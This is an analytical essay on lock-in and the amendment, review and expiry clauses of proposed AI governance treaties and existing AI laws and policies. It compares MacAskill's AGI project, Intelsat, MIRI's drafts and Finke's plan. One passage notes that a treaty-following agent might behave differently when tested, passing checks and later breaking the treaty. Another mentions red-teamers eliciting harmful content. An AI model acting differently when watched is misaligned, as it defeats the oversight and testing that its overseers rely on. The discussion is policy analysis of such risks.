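*AGI and Lock-in* allows that hardly anyone may want an institution whose goals they could not later change. But it also gives a reason to expect some features of society to become fixed. If there is a constant chance each year of entering a state that lasts, society will enter one eventually. At 1 percent a year, the chance that it has done so passes one half after 69 years. Nobody knows the actual rate, though, and it could fall if people saw the danger and guarded against it.

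MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good or bad the long-run future could be, mostly through events other than human extinction or AI systems taking power. One of his reasons is what he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Leaders who are secure for ten years can use that time to become secure for another twenty, then another forty, so they don't need permanent control at the start.

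The idea works only if each stage is very likely to succeed. If every stage has a 90 percent chance, the leaders have a 48 percent chance of completing seven stages, which would take 1,270 years. If they instead had a 90 percent chance of surviving each decade, they would have about 1 chance in 650,000 of lasting that long. But their chance of completing twenty stages is only 12 percent, and it keeps falling with each further stage. To keep control indefinitely, they would need the risk to shrink at each stage, as well as the stages to get longer.

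These forecasts also assume that AGI will arrive and greatly speed up technological progress. Kolt takes the prospect of superintelligence seriously but says there are compelling reasons to question whether anyone can build it. MacAskill's estimate is a considered judgment, and there is no record of similar cases to check it against.

### Making elections and expiry dates credible

The same technology could help people keep their institutions open to change. A constitution could direct AI systems to protect elections and leave everything else to the voters. If a president stayed in office after losing an election, the systems that pay officials and direct the army would stop accepting his orders. Losing parties could then hand over power with less fear that the winners would cancel the next election.

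Enforcement by AI would help less against presidents who extend their time in office by amending the constitution, which is the usual method. An enforcer that accepts every valid amendment would accept many of those changes. To stop them, drafters would have to make the amendment rule itself hard to abuse, for example by requiring an election between two votes on an amendment.

AI systems could help more with scheduled reviews that depend on reluctant officials, such as Oklahoma's overdue vote on a constitutional convention. An automated election system could put the question on the ballot when it was due, and another system could release money for the delegates. Neither would overcome voters' opposition to a convention, which has been the more common obstacle in recent decades. Automatic enforcement could also make expiry dates more dangerous, because a useful safeguard would lapse on time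 even if a deadlocked legislature needed another week to renew it.

The effect of AI enforcement also depends on whom the systems police. Kolt warns that AI agents could make "perfect enforcement" possible by detecting and punishing even the smallest offences. People could then no longer resist an unjust law through civil disobedience, and anyone who wanted to challenge a law might be punished before a court heard them. Systems that only refuse unlawful orders from officials would avoid much of this danger, because they would not need to watch every citizen. MacAskill's version needs more surveillance, since its enforcers also look for attempts to build disloyal military and police systems.

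*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, applies the idea of refusal to treaties. It proposes AI agents that follow their government's instructions unless doing so would break a particular treaty. Before acting, an agent would identify any provisions that its goal or plan might breach and compare plausible readings of them. If the text was unclear, the agent could consult other sources, such as the rulings of an arbitration body. It would then estimate the risk of a breach and refuse to act if the risk was too high. The acceptable risk would have to be very low, because agents could act so often. If they took 10,000 actions that each carried a 1 percent risk, they would commit about 100 breaches.

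Treaty-following AI agents could make possible some agreements that governments now avoid. Inspections can reveal military secrets, and limits built into the agents might reduce the need for inspections. A country behind in AI may also doubt the leading country's promise to share the benefits, since the leader could break that promise once far ahead. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that the agents could make such promises "nearly irrevocable". The countries that agreed to make the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent in 1995 had no comparable guarantee that the nuclear powers would disarm.

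A treaty for AI agents could contain the usual clauses on review, amendment, withdrawal and expiry. If agents followed these clauses as strictly as the rest of the treaty, a government would know that a temporary limit would end, and might accept one that it would refuse to make permanent. Because agents can process very long texts, drafters could also write rules that take effect only under specified future conditions. Such rules would reduce the need for later amendments, but only for changes the drafters had foreseen.

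Today's agents are not ready for this role. *Treaty-Following AI* reports that anonymous AI-written submissions to a leading international law competition in 2025 earned average to superior scores, though the judges found the legal analysis weak. In another experiment, the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked AI models about international rules that arise from the practice of states. The models correctly described how lawyers identify such rules but did not use that method, relying instead on a general search that included reports by non-profit groups. Treaty partners could test agents until they agreed with the answers, but an agent that behaves differently when tested could pass and later break the treaty. Two governments' agents might also each read the same clause in their own government's favour.

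Governments would also keep control of the machines. In discussing legal responsibility, *Treaty-Following AI* argues that a government has effective control over its agents because it supplies their computing power and should be able to stop them at any moment. It could therefore also replace its treaty-following agents with others, or give forbidden work to a department whose agents the treaty doesn't cover. Its partners would have to keep checking which systems it was running. With good checks, the agents would make secret violations difficult, but the government could still abandon the treaty openly. That is useful if the treaty turns out to be a mistake, but a country waiting for its promised share of the benefits would have a weaker guarantee than "nearly irrevocable" suggests.

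## Revision clauses in proposals for governing advanced AI

If AI systems could enforce a treaty exactly as written, its drafters would have to get the amendment clause right before anyone switched the systems on. Researchers have proposed treaties for advanced AI with clauses on amendment, review and withdrawal, though no government has adopted one. We can compare these proposals by asking who can block a change, what happens if the parties don't agree on one, and which country will be strong enough to refuse when the terms come up for renegotiation. The last question matters more for AI than for most subjects, because the technology might greatly change the balance of power among countries between the time they sign a treaty and the time they review it.

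### Intelsat's temporary terms

MacAskill's proposal for an international project to build AGI is modeled on Intelsat, which owned and ran the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States had a large technical lead in the early 1960s and could have built a network alone. The US wanted partners because a shared network would help it win over developing countries during the Cold War. In August 1964 it signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia.

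Votes depended on how much each member expected to use the network, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted long-distance domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, and this raised the American share to 60.1 percent. That share would shrink as new members joined, but never below 50.5 percent, so nothing could pass without American consent.

However, fourteen kinds of important decision needed the United States' votes plus another 12.5 percent, which required some European support. If members disagreed for 60 days about certain matters, such as the budget or launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5 percent, so the Europeans could delay those decisions but not block them.

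In return for these terms, the United States promised to negotiate permanent ones later. It convened a conference in February 1969, and the members agreed on a text in May 1971, after Japan and Australia had proposed a compromise. The new agreement (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981) could take effect only after two thirds of the interim members, holding two thirds of the investment quotas, had joined. The United States held more than half of the quotas, so by staying out it could have blocked the agreement and kept the interim terms, which favoured it.

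The United States joined the new Intelsat agreement, which took effect in February 1973, even though it capped the American vote at 40 percent, however much the country used the satellite network. The agreement also took management of the network away from COMSAT, the American company that had run it, and gave members a procedure for setting up separate regional networks.

### Why the United States gave up its majority

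According to Forethought, everyone involved in 1964 expected the American technical lead to shrink and the Europeans to bargain from a stronger position later. So American negotiators tried to make the interim period as long as possible. They cared most about early decisions, especially the choice of a satellite system that would reach developing countries as well as the profitable routes between America and Europe. By 1969 Intelsat had global coverage, and the United States had less to gain from keeping its majority.

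It also still needed its partners. A global network was useless without ground stations in other countries, and an international body allocated radio frequencies, with one vote for each country. Refusing to share power might have pushed the Europeans towards a rival system, which they had considered in the early 1960s but did not yet have the technology to build.

Intelsat is therefore good evidence that a leading country will accept temporary control when it wants to move fast and expects its lead to shrink, but much weaker evidence that a promise to renegotiate can make a country give up power when its lead has grown.

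Intelsat's later history also shows how slowly a treaty can change even when no single country has a veto. Its members privatised it in 2001 but kept a small intergovernmental body, ITSO, to oversee the company. ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XII(c)(ii)* (2026) recounts that in March 2007 more than two thirds of the countries at a meeting approved an amendment to protect the network's orbital positions and radio frequencies. Governments then each had to accept it, and it took effect only on 16 January 2017. ITSO explains that from that date it applied to every member, including those that had not accepted it. This rule stops a few slow governments from holding up everyone else indefinitely, but a procedure that takes almost ten years would be little use for a technology that changes every few months.

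### MacAskill's treaty for an AGI project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains MacAskill's plain-English draft of a treaty. Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would fund the development of AGI together and restrict the training of frontier models outside the project. MacAskill wants to prevent any one country from controlling superintelligence and to avoid locking in major decisions where possible. He is confident that many of the specifics are wrong, but includes them so that others can criticise them.

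The treaty would be interim. Its members would have to agree on definitive arrangements within five years after AGI was developed or in 2045, whichever came first. If AGI arrived in 2043, they would have only two years, and if it had not arrived by 2045, they would have to agree on those arrangements without having seen it.

Under MacAskill's draft, an expert committee would decide, if necessary, when the project had reached AGI, but it doesn't specify who appoints the committee. This could matter, because a country that benefits from the interim terms would want the committee to set a late date.

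### Who could amend the AGI treaty

Amendments to MacAskill's treaty need two thirds of the votes, which are proportional to equity. The United States gets 52 percent of the equity and the other eight founders share 15 percent. Countries that don't attack members or train frontier models without permission share a reserve of 10 percent. The project sells the remaining 23 percent in stages to new members and companies, but companies get no votes.

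The United States could block any amendment, since the others hold at most 48 percent. Whether it could pass one alone depends on how much of the equity carries votes. Shares that companies own don't carry votes, and presumably neither do shares that the project hasn't sold yet. It is less clear whether the 10 percent reserve does. The draft makes votes proportional to equity, but it lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only, and many countries in good standing would not be members.

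| Equity that carries votes | US share of votes | Share of all nine founders | Could the US amend the treaty alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 52% | 67% | No |
| All except the 23% for sale | 67.5% | 87% | Yes |
| All except the 10% reserve | 57.8% | 74.4% | No |
| Only the founders' equity | 77.6% | 100% | Yes |

The United States could therefore amend the treaty by itself on the first day, before the project had sold any of the 23 percent. It would lose this power if other countries later bought enough of those shares. If the reserve carries votes, companies would have to buy at least 22 of the 23 percentage points for the United States to keep two thirds of the votes, but 12 would be enough if the reserve carries none.

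When all the equity carries votes, the United States cannot pass an amendment alone. The nine founders together can, because they hold 67 percent, slightly more than the required two thirds. Even if China joined, bought the entire 23 percent and won over every country that shares the reserve, its side would have only 33 percent and could not stop an amendment that all the founders supported. But the amendment would fail if even one founder with more than a third of a percentage point changed sides.

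MacAskill intended a stronger check on American power. The main part of his proposal requires major decisions to be approved by two thirds of the founding members as well as two thirds of the votes. With nine founders, the United States would need at least five others, and any four could block a change. The treaty text in his appendix omits the requirement for founders' approval. Intelsat's rule, under which the United States needed another 12.5 percent, was safer in this respect because it required outside support however many shares carried votes.

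The two-thirds rule also applies to the deadline for permanent terms, since the treaty doesn't protect that clause from amendment. In some of these cases, the United States could postpone or cancel the renegotiation without anyone else's agreement.

### Renegotiating after one country has pulled ahead

MacAskill's draft sets a deadline for permanent terms but no default if the members miss it. The interim terms might continue, as Intelsat's did until its permanent agreement took effect in 1973. The United States would then keep its 52 percent and have little reason to accept less. Alternatively, the treaty might lapse, leaving members free to build AGI separately and without agreed rules for the models they already own together. That would hurt the weakest members most, so they might accept poor terms to avoid it.

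A bargaining example shows why the timing matters. Suppose cooperation between the United States and its partners is worth 100, and each side gets what it could get alone plus half of what cooperation adds. Before AGI, the United States could get 50 alone and its partners 20. Cooperation adds 30, so the United States gets 65 and its partners 35. If AGI lets the United States get 95 alone while its partners could get nothing alone, cooperation adds only 5. The United States then gets 97.5 and its partners 2.5.

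Both sides at Intelsat expected the weaker partners' position to improve over time, but with AGI the leader may benefit from waiting instead. The Netherlands makes machines that American chip production depends on, and Taiwan makes the chips, so Forethought thinks American allies have more bargaining power over AGI than they had over satellites, but that they could lose it once the United States owned enough chips or had built its own chip industry. In that case, they would have less bargaining power when renegotiating the treaty than they had before signing it.

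Forethought acknowledges that a country that expects its dominance to grow may be less willing to give up later influence in exchange for early control. Forethought also leaves open whether anyone could enforce the members' commitments after one of them gained a decisive advantage. Intelsat's precedent can't settle this, because no member ever became strong enough to do without the rest.

MacAskill proposes technical measures that would give the other founders some power. Leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, so that using them would require the agreement of two thirds of the founders. These measures would matter more at the renegotiation than voting shares, because an outvoted country could still withhold something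 the United States needed. They would fail if the United States had already used AGI to build data centres and models outside the project. The treaty text in the appendix doesn't include these measures.

The members could instead settle the permanent terms before AGI exists, while they still need one another. But they would have to write them without knowing what AGI can do, which is one of the main reasons for making the first agreement temporary. As a compromise, they could agree beforehand on the default and on limits to any country's vote, and leave technical questions until later.

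### A treaty that any country could keep from changing

Other researchers want a treaty to prevent superintelligence (AI that is smarter than humans at every cognitive task) rather than to build it jointly. The website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Its drafters offer it as an illustration and say that they are not well versed in international law. The treaty would limit the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model, and restrict research that could make those limits ineffective.

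The treaty has separate procedures for changing its technical details and its main text. Under Article III, a council of 15 countries can change the limits on computing power by majority vote if it fails to reach consensus within 24 hours. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats but no vetoes, and the treaty's members elect the other ten. Eight votes are enough to change a limit if all 15 countries vote, and six are enough if only ten attend, the minimum allowed.

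*Article XIV* makes the main text much harder to amend. A third of the member countries must support considering an amendment. If the council recommends the change, it takes effect unless even one country rejects it within 90 days. Because countries that don't respond are counted as consenting, this rule is easier to meet than the one in the Articles of Confederation, where a state could block an amendment by doing nothing. But amendments are still unlikely to pass in a large group. If 150 countries had joined and each had a 1 percent chance of objecting, independently of the others, an amendment would pass only 22 percent of the time.

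This arrangement makes some unimportant provisions harder to change than the most important ones. The main text places the first review conference in Geneva, so any member could block a move to Vienna. The limit on the computing power a developer may use largely determines what the treaty prohibits, yet eight council members could raise it so far that it no longer restrained anyone, or lower it far enough to stop harmless work. Technical limits need to change quickly in a fast-moving field, but a procedure that treats them all as minor details gives little protection to the most important ones.

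### Two countries that could amend the treaty for everyone

In November 2025, MIRI's researchers published a revised version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It replaces the council of 15 with one that initially has only two members, the United States and China. Either can veto a technical change, and they can amend the main text as soon as both agree. Other countries may recommend amendments, but the council need not adopt them. The two members could admit others, though MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" just the United States and China.

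The first draft of the agreement let any member block an amendment to the main text. In the revised version, only the United States and China vote on amendments, and both must agree. Other countries have to accept the changes they make. Scher and colleagues argue that this reflects where most of the power over AI lies, and that the agreement can adapt faster if fewer countries have to approve a change. They also think that requiring consensus would protect the agreement against short-term pressure to weaken it.

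A country that disliked an amendment could leave, but it would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. After that, other countries could still take action against it, including military action, if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. The first draft's *Article XV* has almost the same terms. Because leaving would be so hard, a country's continued membership would be poor evidence that it accepted the council's amendments. Madison's argument from tacit consent has the same weakness when objecting is hard.

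These terms are meant to keep a country from becoming dangerous by leaving. North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on to build nuclear weapons. A government that gives up its chips before leaving can't use them to race ahead. But if it refused, the others would have to take the chips by force or accept the breach. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, but leave them out of the draft.

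### When an unchanged limit becomes weaker

The revised version of the proposal bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic computer calculations) and requires approval for runs above 10²². If the United States and China can't agree on a change, the existing rules continue. This seems to favour caution, because neither country can loosen the limits alone.

But the same number of operations produces more capable AI as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the permitted 10²⁴ operations would achieve as much after three years as 2.7 × 10²⁵ did at the start. The treaty restricts research into better methods for this reason, but its drafters expect some progress despite the ban. If a deadlock kept the limit unchanged, it would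 therefore become a weaker restriction over time.

The head of the treaty's technical body could respond by tightening a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The first draft let a majority of the council keep the change in place, while the revised version lets either the United States or China end it by withholding approval. The draft doesn't specify whether the head could impose the same change again as soon as it lapsed.

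A ban that lasts too long would also be hard to correct. The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the limits, including a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and strong controls on misuse. But the treaty doesn't include these conditions, so either country could keep the limits in force even if the world met them. The council must hold a review conference every three years and invite all members, but the conference can't amend anything.

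The case for accepting this risk resembles Condorcet's argument for supermajorities. If superintelligence could kill everyone, building it too early would be irreversible, whereas people could still build it after an overlong ban. How much weight this deserves depends on how likely one thinks the catastrophe is and how much harm a long ban would do. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse the monitoring of researchers and data centres for authoritarian purposes, but they think unrestricted development carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule. Anyone who could veto lifting the limits could also stop that monitoring from being ended.

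### Finke's five-year term

Finke proposes that limits on training should end after five years. His plan assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed an agreement limiting computing power. At the start, they would set up an organisation to work out the conditions for safely relaxing the limits. If the signatories couldn't agree on its proposals by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

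Finke borrows the idea of postponing a difficult question from the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed countries to research before they agreed on binding cuts. He would apply the limits from the start and postpone only the conditions for lifting them, so negotiators would not have to define safe AI before they knew how to recognise it.

One of his examples shows how easily a treaty could rely on a bad test. Researchers paid people to look for prompts that would make an AI system produce harmful content. After 3,000 hours, nobody had succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If a treaty had made passing the first test a condition for lifting its limits, countries might have relaxed them even though the system could still be made to produce harmful content.

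The organisation's proposals would need the signatories' approval because a panel of experts might weigh the risks differently from governments, such as by caring more about rogue AI and less about unemployment. But unanimous approval would be hard to get. If each of the 32 NATO members and China independently had a 95 percent chance of accepting a proposal, all 33 would accept it only 18 percent of the time. Finke suggests that a chosen group of signatories could decide instead, though he doesn't say which.

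If they agree on neither the conditions nor an extension, the limits end. This default helps whoever wants to resume development, while MIRI's helps whoever wants to keep the ban. A country that expected to win an unrestricted race could refuse every proposal and wait for the term to run out, so a country that feared the race would have to make concessions to get an extension, even if it was right about the danger.

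Individual countries could also leave after four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened their interests. Finke chose this period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If a country outside the agreement obtained enough chips to compete with the leaders and started to build a data centre, the signatories would have time to respond. Among 86 international agreements in an earlier study, 28 percent had notice periods of four months or less. MIRI's 12-month notice period would give the remaining members more time to protect themselves, but it might hold a country to the limits while an outsider overtook it. If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

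| Text | Who can block a change | If nobody agrees | Who may be strong enough to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat's move to permanent terms | The United States, among others | The interim terms continue | The United States, though it expected its lead to shrink |
| MacAskill's AGI treaty | The United States, and sometimes nobody else | Not stated | Whoever controls AGI |
| MIRI's first draft, main text | Any member | The old text continues | Any member, at least formally |
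| MIRI's revised version | The United States or China | The old text continues | The United States or China |
| Finke's plan | Any signatory, unless a smaller group decides | The limits end | A country that expects to win an unrestricted race |

### Revising the AI laws that already exist

Ordinary laws on AI are easier to change than any of these treaties would be. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lets the European Commission adjust certain technical provisions itself. One is the amount of training computation, 10²⁵ operations, above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. Either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can reject an adjustment. The Commission holds this power for five years at a time. Under a normal sunset clause the power would lapse unless legislators renewed it, but here it renews automatically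 unless Parliament or the Council objects.

Changing the Act's main duties takes new legislation. Many of its rules for high-risk systems, such as those that help select job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were late. The National Law Review reported that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. The law postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. It also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

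Here the deadline put pressure on those who wanted a delay, because the duties would have applied on time without an agreed change. The EU's legislators corrected a timetable that had proved unrealistic, but the rules had not yet applied to anyone, so they could learn from the late standards but not from how well the duties worked. Repeated postponement would also let opponents avoid a law without winning a vote to repeal it.

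The best-known proposal in the United States to put an end date in an AI statute would have limited regulation rather than AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their laws on AI for ten years. Some senators tried to save the ban by shortening it to five years, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. Because states could not have tried different rules during the ban, Congress would have had less evidence to draw on when it ended than a temporary law normally provides.

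California's 2025 law on frontier AI instead requires a state department to assess each year whether the law's main definitions still fit the technology and to recommend changes to the legislature. If legislators ignore the advice, the old definitions remain. This arrangement avoids an accidental lapse but puts less pressure on legislators to act than the expiry dates Texas sets for its agencies.

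### Anthropic's pledge to pause

AI companies can change their own safety policies even more easily. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped that pledge in a new version on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

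Anthropic reasoned that a careful company that stopped alone would leave AI development to less careful ones. The argument has some force, because the pledge was meant to make AI development safer, and a pause that only changed which company was ahead might not do so. The company had also learned more about its competitors since making the pledge. People who support revisable rules can hardly object to a company changing a policy it now thinks mistaken.

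The problem is that the company itself decided whether to keep the promise. Under the earlier policy, Anthropic's board could approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose its directors. No regulator, customer or rival had to agree. A pledge to pause is most useful when pausing is expensive, which is also when the company has the strongest reason to revise it. The newsletter Transformer titled its article on the change "The end of voluntary pauses".

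The new condition also works badly if several companies adopt it. When two companies are level, neither has a significant lead, so neither has to pause, even if both consider their safeguards inadequate and each would pause if the other did.
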